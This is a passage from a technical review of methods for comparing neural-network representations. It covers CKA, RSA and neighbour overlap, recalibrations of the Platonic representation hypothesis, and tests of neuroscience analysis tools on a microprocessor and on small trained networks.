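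A permutation null works for any similarity score. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the rows of one activity matrix, so that one network's activations for the cat may be paired with the other's for the car, and recomputes the score after each shuffle. Unlike the column-by-column shuffle, this preserves each network's geometry and destroys only the correspondence between the two networks.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

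*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and captions are two kinds of shadow cast by the same events.

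"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which further limits how much they can differ.

Huh and colleagues also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one description. The proof concerns models that learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the dot product between such a model's representations of two observations approaches their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Because images and descriptions match one-to-one, their co-occurrence probabilities are the same, so image and text models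 learn the same geometry. Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the proof does not cover this.

Their main measure was neighbour overlap. For each input $i$, it takes the $k$ nearest inputs in each network, $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$, and calculates the share that appear in both:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|$$

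Chance is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the number of units. Huh and colleagues used $k=10$.

The first experiment compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more alike in which photographs they represented as neighbours. The second experiment gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to image models and the matching captions to language models. For each pair of models, it recorded the highest overlap in neighbours between any layer of one and any layer of the other. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with the image models, and those with more overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

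The highest overlap between an image model and a language model was 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Overlap by chance would be about 0.01, so the models clearly had something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement.

They report basing some of their choices on early results. CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. A language model's last token had given no strong signal, so they averaged its activations over all tokens. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbour overlap.

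### Correcting for width and depth

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić asked whether the trend could arise because larger models are wider and deeper. Greater width raises the CKA score expected by chance, and greater depth gives the researcher more pairs of layers to choose from. An image model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 pairs, and the best of 384 chance scores will be higher than the average one.

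They corrected for both with a permutation null that includes the choice of layers. Each shuffle reassigns the captions in the same way for every layer, then takes the highest score over all pairs of layers again. If $\tau$ is roughly the 95th percentile of these maxima, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

An observed score of 0.90 becomes 0.50 if the threshold is 0.80, and a perfect score remains 1.

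Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ranking by capability. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. CKNNA is a version of CKA restricted to shared nearest neighbours.

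| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | All inputs | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | 10 nearest inputs | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | 10 nearest inputs | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

The trends in the paper's other global measures also disappeared. A version of CKA that depends mainly on distances between nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration. The paper concludes that models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. It calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. Comparing video models with language models gave a similar result if the video models were large enough.

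### How near a neighbour has to be

With 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours make up about one percent of the data. For a photograph of a car, these may just be the other vehicles in the set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) therefore repeats the measurement with up to 15 million images and captions. In this larger set, the photograph's nearest neighbours in the image model may be cars seen from the same angle, while its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model may be captions about the same make.

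For one pair of models, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still about 12,000 times chance, but fewer than one shared neighbour per ten inputs. Pairs of image models or of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. When the number of neighbours grew to one percent of the data, agreement between images and text was stable. The local agreement that survived calibration therefore concerned fairly broad groups.

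Koepke and colleagues also tested whether longer captions would increase the agreement between image and language models. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard set with labelled categories, agreement stopped improving once the captions reached 100 to 250 words. With long captions, CKA between image and language models reached 83–92 percent of its value between pairs of image models, but RSA reached only 51–58 percent. They attribute the difference to fine detail. One of their own results complicates this explanation. RSA calculated separately within each category reached 77–85 percent of the value for image models, so image and language models were fairly similar in which photographs within a category they represented as alike.

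The link between capability and overlap also weakened. Among recent language models, better scores on four tests of reasoning and knowledge were no longer associated with more overlap, although the trend partly continued on the benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used.

### Preregistered tests of the competing accounts

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these studies seem to conflict partly because they test different kinds of agreement. If two networks agree on all distances, they must also agree on the order of distances and on neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. For example, squaring every distance would leave each input's neighbours the same but could lower CKA. The team preregistered many of its tests, recording the predictions and decision rules before running them.

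The neighbour results largely supported Koepke and colleagues' measurements. As the number of photographs rose from 256 to 16,384, the median neighbour overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but pairs of Pythia models trained from different random seeds showed almost no decline. Overlap depended mainly on the number of neighbours as a share of the data. A preregistered test with three sentence-embedding models confirmed this for 10 and 100 neighbours. A second preregistered test was meant to check a formula for the decline, but it was not run because every method of estimating the formula's inputs failed a preliminary check.

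They disagree with Gröger and colleagues mainly about the loss of the CKA trend. The layers with the highest chance score tend to determine the calibration threshold, and these may not be the layers with the best observed score. Suppose a small model's best pair of layers scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, while a larger model's scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.25. Calibration gives 0.33 for the small model and 0.27 for the large one, which reverses their order. If the layers had been chosen in advance, with the same raw scores and a threshold of 0.05 for both models, the calibrated scores would be 0.37 and 0.42, and the larger model would still score higher.

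Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between model size and the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

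The trend disappeared, reversed or weakened in the three families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the score. In Pythia, the score grew faster and the trend persisted, contrary to the preregistered prediction that it would fall by at least 0.10. When the team compared only middle layers or only last layers, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. Calibration barely changed the trends in neighbour overlap and debiased CKA. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

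The evidence for their explanation is incomplete. They predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it still reversed, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The calibrated maximum is still a valid test of whether two models share anything, but it is less suitable for comparing how much different models share, because the amount subtracted varies from model to model.

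Capping extreme activations before the comparison may matter even more. Huh and colleagues had capped values above the 95th percentile to limit their influence. When Shi and colleagues left out this step in BLOOMZ's middle layers, the size trend changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. In this model family, even the local trend that survived calibration depended on capping a few extreme activations.

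The team also tested whether image and language models order distances the same way and differ only in scale. If so, a curve that converts one model's distances into the other's should remove most of the difference between them. The best such curve explained only about 0.1 percent more than a straight line did, so the two kinds of model also differ in how they order distances.

In a small mathematical model, two training methods produced the same order with different distances, and all nine main preregistered predictions held. The predicted pattern did not appear in real image networks, where even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of runs trained by the two methods.

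### How much data a comparison needs

A correction for chance does not show how precise a score is. In November 2026, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in general. Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated networks but can still be too high or too low on average for related ones. They studied a distance built from the same quantities:

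$$\text{CKD}^2=S(K,K)+S(L,L)-2S(K,L)$$

Here each table is first divided by its network's number of units. This distance does have an unbiased estimator, which also leaves out terms that compare a unit with itself. With $n$ inputs and $p_A$ and $p_B$ recorded units, the estimator's variance is at most

$$C\left[\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right],\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1n+\frac1{p_A}+\frac1{p_B}$$

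The rate does not depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so comparing networks on photographs need not take far more data than comparing them on simple stimuli. With 100 inputs and 100 units from each network, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. Increasing only the inputs, to 10,000, lowers it to 0.02, while using 200 inputs and 200 units from each network lowers it to 0.015. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend recording similar numbers of inputs and units. The pattern held in random networks, trained image networks and recordings from two monkeys.

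Every unit in a language model is available, so the number of inputs is more likely to be the limit. The constant $C$ also depends on the fourth power of the activations' deviations from their average, so the massive activations in some language models could make the bound too loose to be useful. Unlike CKA, the distance changes when all of a network's activations double, so it is harder to compare models whose activations have different scales. Xiong and colleagues did not use the distance to retest the Platonic hypothesis.

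### Symmetries in the chosen inputs

A similarity score can also be too low. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, May 2026) describes networks that do the same job equally well but have different similarity tables. The simplest example has four neurons whose preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

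Suppose the stimuli are north, east, south and west. If four neurons prefer these directions, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the dot product between the responses to north and east is 0. If all four preferences turn by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71, and the same dot product is 0.5. Weighted sums of the neurons' activity can recover the direction perfectly in both cases. But linear CKA between the two networks is 0.82 for these four stimuli, because turning the neurons' preferences around the circle does not rotate their joint activity.

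This effect shrinks when many broadly tuned neurons cover the circle. When each activity vector is scaled to length 1, the dot product for a particular pair of stimuli can vary by 0.5 with four neurons but by only 0.04 with twelve. But training can undo the benefit of having many neurons. In some of the researchers' networks, the neurons formed four groups, with the same preferences within each group. In others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

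Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders on rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. CKA between two networks fell as the offset between their neurons' preferred angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91. Reconstruction quality had no clear relation to a network's offset. The similarity tables of three standard image models also changed with the starting angle of the rotated images, but the researchers did not show that this difference was irrelevant to what the models do.

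The two networks in such a comparison are equivalent only for tasks that treat every angle the same, unlike telling upright letters from rotated ones. Correcting the score requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and the researchers show that an existing correction for structure in the inputs does not generally remove the problem. The confound makes equivalent networks look different, so it is unlikely to explain the rising overlap between image and language models. It matters more for circular concepts, such as days of the week or compass directions, when two networks divide the circle at different points.

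### What population similarity adds to matching features

Suppose network A has one unit for feature $x$ and one for an independent feature $y$ with the same variance. Network B's units carry $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$. The two networks carry the same information, and their CKA is 1 because B's activity is a rotation of A's. However, the best match between single units has a correlation of only 0.71. A population score can therefore detect shared geometry that matching individual neurons would miss.

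The advantage over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is less certain. If $x$ and $y$ are rarely active, an SAE trained on each network might recover both, and the features would then match one to one. The studies of the Platonic hypothesis did not compare their scores with matched SAE features. Matching features would probably miss some of what the models share. SAE features vary between training runs, and a list of matched weekday features would not show how the weekdays are arranged, which a distance table records directly.

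A single score does not identify which features two models share. Koepke and colleagues had to separate differences between categories from differences within them to determine what kind of agreement they were measuring. A score also does not establish what the models' activity represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance cannot solve the disjunction problem. For example, if a state responds to dogs and also to foxes seen at night, correlation alone does not settle whether it represents "dog" or "dog or fox".

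Model stitching could test whether networks with similar representations can use each other's activations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained linear map. If the combined network works well, the later layers can use the other network's activations. Huh and colleagues cite stitching as evidence for convergence, but the reanalyses did not test whether calibrated similarity predicts which pairs of layers will work when stitched. A useful score should predict this better than pairing layers at the same relative depth. It is unlikely to predict it perfectly, because stitching allows linear transformations that CKA counts as differences.

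## Tests on systems whose workings are known

No one fully understands how a language model works, so none of the language-model studies could check its results against a complete answer. Researchers have therefore tried neuroscience's tools on systems they understand better, including a microprocessor and small networks trained to compute known features. The tools found real structure in both, but they poorly explained how the chip works and largely missed features that the networks computed without error. None of these studies fitted a pairwise maximum-entropy model, so its couplings have not yet been fairly tested on a system whose workings are known.

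### A microprocessor as a test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, analysed a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers know what each part of the chip does, including the registers that hold numbers and the circuits that add them. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, and recorded the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

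In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. The change made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games happened to need while starting up, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording note that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could control exactly which code the chip was running. Researchers who ablate parts of a language model have more of this control, because they can choose the task.

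A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five shown in the study directly controls brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. Tuning can mislead in artificial networks too. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* reports that in an image network studied by Grace Lindsay's team, the units that fired only for certain objects had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things.

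Jonas and Kording reduced the number of dimensions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activity of all the transistors as sums of a few patterns that are never negative. They set the number of patterns to six by hand because six was the easiest to interpret, and correlated the patterns with 25 known signals. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. The method therefore found real parts of the chip's operation, but knowing that the chip has a clock does not explain how it adds two numbers.

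### Weak correlations and strong collective patterns

The analysis closest to the retinal study used 64 transistors that switched at about the average rate during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs were very weakly correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch on together. Schneidman and colleagues had found the same pattern in salamander retinal cells.

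A shared clock is enough to produce weak pairwise correlations together with strong collective patterns. Suppose 64 units have no effect on one another, but each fires with a probability of 0.02 in one phase of a clock and 0.18 in the other. The correlation between any two units is 0.07, within the range of most pairs in the retina. All 64 are silent in 14 percent of time steps, compared with 0.1 percent for independent units with the same average rate. This combination is therefore not evidence of brain-like organisation, or even of direct interactions between the units.

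The match does not undermine the main retinal result, however, because Schneidman and colleagues also showed that a pairwise model accounted for most of the correlation, whereas Jonas and Kording tested only independence. A pairwise model might fit the chip badly, but if it fitted well, its couplings could be compared with the chip's complete wiring diagram. Adding the clock as an extra variable would show how many of the couplings came from shared timing. With 64 transistors, the model would have 2,080 fields and couplings to estimate.

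Average activity in regions of the chip also had a roughly power-law spectrum, meaning its strength fell smoothly as frequency rose. Jonas and Kording see little reason to think a processor is near a critical point, although some neuroscientists treat this kind of spectrum as a sign that a system is.

### Whether a chip is a fair substitute

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors in many ways. Brains do far more in parallel, a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. But Jonas and Kording still see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

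The objection is stronger for trained networks. On the chip, 44 percent of the transistors each stopped every game when forced on, whereas masking a random 15 percent of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons barely reduced its accuracy at sorting news. Many population statistics are meant to detect information spread over many units, but the chip was designed to keep much of its information in specific places. The failures on the chip show that these tools can produce convincing results without explaining a system, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

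Lindsay therefore proposed testing the tools on artificial networks. Their units combine weighted inputs much as neurons do, and some trained networks predict activity in the visual cortex. Researchers can observe everything in these networks, so they can't blame a failed explanation on an unrecorded brain region. They would run each tool on many networks, and many tools on each network, then rank the results by whether they lead to an experiment that confirms them. They would choose the combinations in advance and publish every outcome, including failures.

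The proposal differs from the chip study in that nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because an analyst who knows the answer may be guided by it without noticing, and examples built by hand tend to contain only the kinds of mechanism people already expect. Without a known answer, the tool's findings have to be checked by intervening on the network. This is reasonable, but a successful intervention confirms only what the tool found, while a known answer can also reveal what the tool missed.

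Lindsay's list of tools to test includes dimensionality reduction, representational similarity and network analysis, but not pairwise maximum-entropy models.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

Some later tests applied the tools to questions with a definite answer. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether the usual ways of comparing models with brains could identify a network's design. They replaced the brain recordings with activations from a known image network, then compared these with six candidate networks, one of which had the same design as the known network. In most cases, the matching candidate had been trained from a different random start.

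Linear regression, which predicts the target network's units from weighted sums of a candidate network's units, gave the wrong design the highest score for several layers. It matched layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, to CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist making the same mistake would conclude that a brain area used feedback when it did not. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ranked the correct design first for every target, although some wrong designs scored nearly as high.

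In a harder test, Han and colleagues examined whether a score could identify the general type of network when the exact design was not a candidate. This test is more realistic, because no candidate model has exactly the same design as a brain. They compared 12 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, with 14 vision transformers. For one transformer target, CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two types in seven layers.

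Identification was also worse with pictures of textures and noise than with pictures of objects. Han and colleagues attribute this to the kind of picture, but the texture and noise set had only 135 pictures, while each of the other sets had at least 3,000. CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs, which would bring the scores of right and wrong candidates closer together.

The recordings in these tests had no noise. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) added realistic variability, using judgments instead of activations. They started with about 4.5 million judgments from people who saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. They fitted 20 vision networks to these judgments by learning a linear transformation of each network's activations. They then had each network generate artificial judgments as variable as people's, refitted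 all 20 networks to those judgments, and checked which network predicted them best.

When one of the candidate networks had generated the data, the method correctly identified it less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of judgments. Chance would be 5 percent, so the method works, but its errors consistently favoured some networks over others. One cause was that the learned transformation changed each network's geometry and made the candidates more alike. A flexible comparison therefore improves predictions but makes it harder to tell which network is right.

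### Easy and hard features in the same network

In the next tests, researchers knew which features a network had to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network on lists of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. One output had to copy a single input. The other had to indicate whether the sum of four different inputs was odd, which can't be determined without knowing all four. The two features were independent, and the network learned to compute both without error on new lists.

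Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. For a feature that is present in a share $p$ of the inputs, this is

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without the feature. The easy feature explained over 50 percent and the hard one about 5 percent, even though the network's final step used both in the same way. By the formula, changing the easy feature moved the average activation about three times as far.

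Both features were causally important. Adding or subtracting $\mu_1-\mu_0$, the difference between a feature's two average activations, could reverse the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change, because its two averages were closer together. This matters for ablation controls because a disturbance of a fixed size does more damage to a feature with low variance.

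One reason for the gap is that the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which divides the variance associated with the feature among intermediate steps. For example, it can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either but not both" or by detecting each of the two cases separately. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted variance from every combination of its inputs.

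Rare features also explained less variance. Part of this follows from the formula, since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a feature present in half of inputs and 0.09 for one present in a tenth. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier tended to explain more variance.

The bias sometimes favours harder features. In one experiment, image networks with skip connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. One common training method combined with dropout also slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that low-variance features are the hard ones.

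### How the bias misleads standard analyses

The network's first two principal components showed two clusters, separated only by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these components, the network's output was perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one, and it stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Any test that keeps only the leading components of a language model's activations could miss a feature in the same way. A single direction has more than half of the variance in this network, so its participation ratio must be below 4.

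Judging a regression by the variance it explains is misleading, because a model that represented only the easy feature could explain over half the variance in this network's activity. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) later pointed out in *Representation biases* that the usual benchmark does not solve this problem. Neuroscientists often test whether a model predicts one person's brain activity as well as another person's brain activity does. If two people represent a hard feature in incompatible ways, neither person's activity predicts that part of the other's, so a model can reach the benchmark without representing the feature.

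Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave the most surprising results. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. The table shows why with a simplified CKA calculation, which assumes that a network has one direction for each feature and no other activity.

| Variance of easy and hard features | CKA with easy-only network | CKA with hard-only network |
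|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network trained only on easy features. Using the cosine of the angle between activations instead of ordinary distance gave similar results.

This suggests one reason why the models in studies of the Platonic representation hypothesis agree about broad categories. They may mostly share the simplest features, which then dominate the comparison. Lampinen and colleagues also consider a more optimistic explanation, that learning systems arrive at similar solutions because they face common constraints. Similarity scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

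### Suggested remedies

In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues recommend several measures but doubt that a better measure alone would be enough. Ignoring variance altogether would create a different bias, because much of a network's activity has no effect on its output. In their two-feature network, for example, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to behaviour.

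Interventions can show that a feature matters, but researchers usually use the same biased tools to choose what to intervene on. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of others, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that there is only one mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues therefore want researchers to describe a system's behaviour as completely as possible and find out which parts of its activity produce each behaviour. In the small network, someone who had found only the easy feature would notice that it did not explain the second output. Nobody could list everything a language model does, but the approach still works for a narrow task with known requirements.

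In some systems, even a careful search would find no readable features. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every intermediate result is useful but unreadable. Lampinen and colleagues use this as an extreme case and note that it is too slow for many practical purposes.

### When similar representations imply similar functions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved how far representation and function can come apart in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step:

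$$\hat y = W_2W_1x, \qquad h=W_1x$$

A two-layer linear network maps an input $x$ to hidden activations $W_1x$ and then to the output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. But if the columns of $H$ are the hidden activations for all the inputs, their similarity table changes from $H^\top H$ to $H^\top Q^\top QH$. The two tables are guaranteed to match only if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of networks that solve a given task and found that their similarity tables can be almost arbitrary. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ alters the function but leaves the hidden activations unchanged.

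The hidden similarity table is fixed if the network solves the task with the smallest possible sum of squared hidden activations and squared output weights. It is then the matrix square root of the output similarity table, so two such networks can have the same hidden table only if their outputs match up to a rotation or reflection. Minimizing the sum of squared weights instead also fixes the hidden table, but generally to a somewhat different one, even when networks of the two kinds compute the same function.

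Robustness to noise in the weights favours the first kind of network. Suppose each layer has one weight, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the task requires their product to be 1. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as 10 and 0.1, and input noise affects both versions equally. But noise in $w_2$ is multiplied by the hidden activation, which is ten times larger in the second version. With the noise scaled as in the proof, the added error is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first version and 100.01 for the second. Good performance on new data does not determine the table either.

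Nonlinear networks can also give the same answers with different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its answers on the training images stayed the same.

The proofs cover what networks can do, but training may produce only some of these possibilities. The digit network, for example, had a similarity table organised by digit before the researchers altered it. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent, the usual training method, may favour solutions with small weights, for which RSA is more informative. RSA is therefore more trustworthy when there is independent evidence that both networks have such solutions.

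### Which tools treat variance as importance

The tools in the earlier sections differ in how much weight they give to high-variance features.

| Tool | Does a feature with more variance get more weight? |
|---|---|
| Principal components, participation ratio | Yes, by definition |
| CKA, RSA with ordinary distances | Yes, because larger differences count for more |
| Intrinsic dimension, neighbour overlap | Usually, because large differences help decide which inputs are neighbours |
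| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, because training penalises squared reconstruction error |
| Independent component analysis | Not after rescaling, but keeping only the leading components first can discard weak features |
| Manifold capacity | Partly, because variation in other features lowers a category's capacity |
| Linear probes, linear Fisher information | No, because the readout can amplify a weak direction |
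| Couplings and mutual information between on/off units | Not directly, because they ignore how large an activation is |

In the last row, the pairwise model has a real but limited advantage. Most units in the small network responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one, so their on/off patterns would still mostly follow the easy feature. If the units are sparse autoencoder features, the autoencoder may also have missed low-variance features before anyone fits a coupling.

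The hard feature in these experiments is also the kind of rule that a pairwise model cannot detect. If four units represent independent inputs that are each on half the time, and a fifth represents whether an odd number of them are on, all the couplings are zero, as in the earlier three-unit example.

### A fair test for the pairwise model

The synthetic-shape benchmark for sparse autoencoder features is a partial test, because Bhalla and colleagues knew which shape each data point came from. It tests whether couplings reveal shapes in the data, but not whether they reveal which units perform a computation together. A better test would use networks built with known groups of such units.

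1. Train ten small networks separately, some on easy features and some on hard ones, and record 20 hidden units from each. Put all 200 units in one activity matrix in random order. The ten networks have no connections between them, so the correct groups are known.
2. Choose inputs that make the ten features correlated, so that units in different networks also vary together.
3. Mark each unit as on when it is above its median, which puts the data well outside the regime where a pairwise model is guaranteed to fit. A million inputs would provide about 50 for each of the 20,100 fields and couplings.
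4. Group the units by couplings and by cheaper measures, such as mutual information and ordinary on/off correlation. Use the same clustering method for each, without using the correct groups to choose its settings.
5. Repeat the analysis before training. Units in the same untrained network share inputs, so a method that performs equally well at this stage is detecting shared inputs and not learned function.

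The couplings would pass the test if they recovered the ten groups better than the measures that need less computation, especially when the features were strongly correlated. If a recovered group is correct, removing it should also damage one network's answers without affecting the other nine. Adding units that are almost always on, and setting the threshold at zero instead of the median, would test the couplings where they should have the clearest advantage over co-activation.

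Before using the method on a language model, a researcher should also check whether there are enough data. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) uses a similar check for tests moved from brains to language models, running simulated data from a known source through the test on the new system. To check the couplings, the researcher would generate on/off patterns from a pairwise model with known couplings, matching the real study's number of units, firing rates and number of inputs, then see how many of the couplings the fit recovers. For Xu's attention heads, where the couplings far outnumbered the inputs, this would show whether any individual coupling can be trusted.
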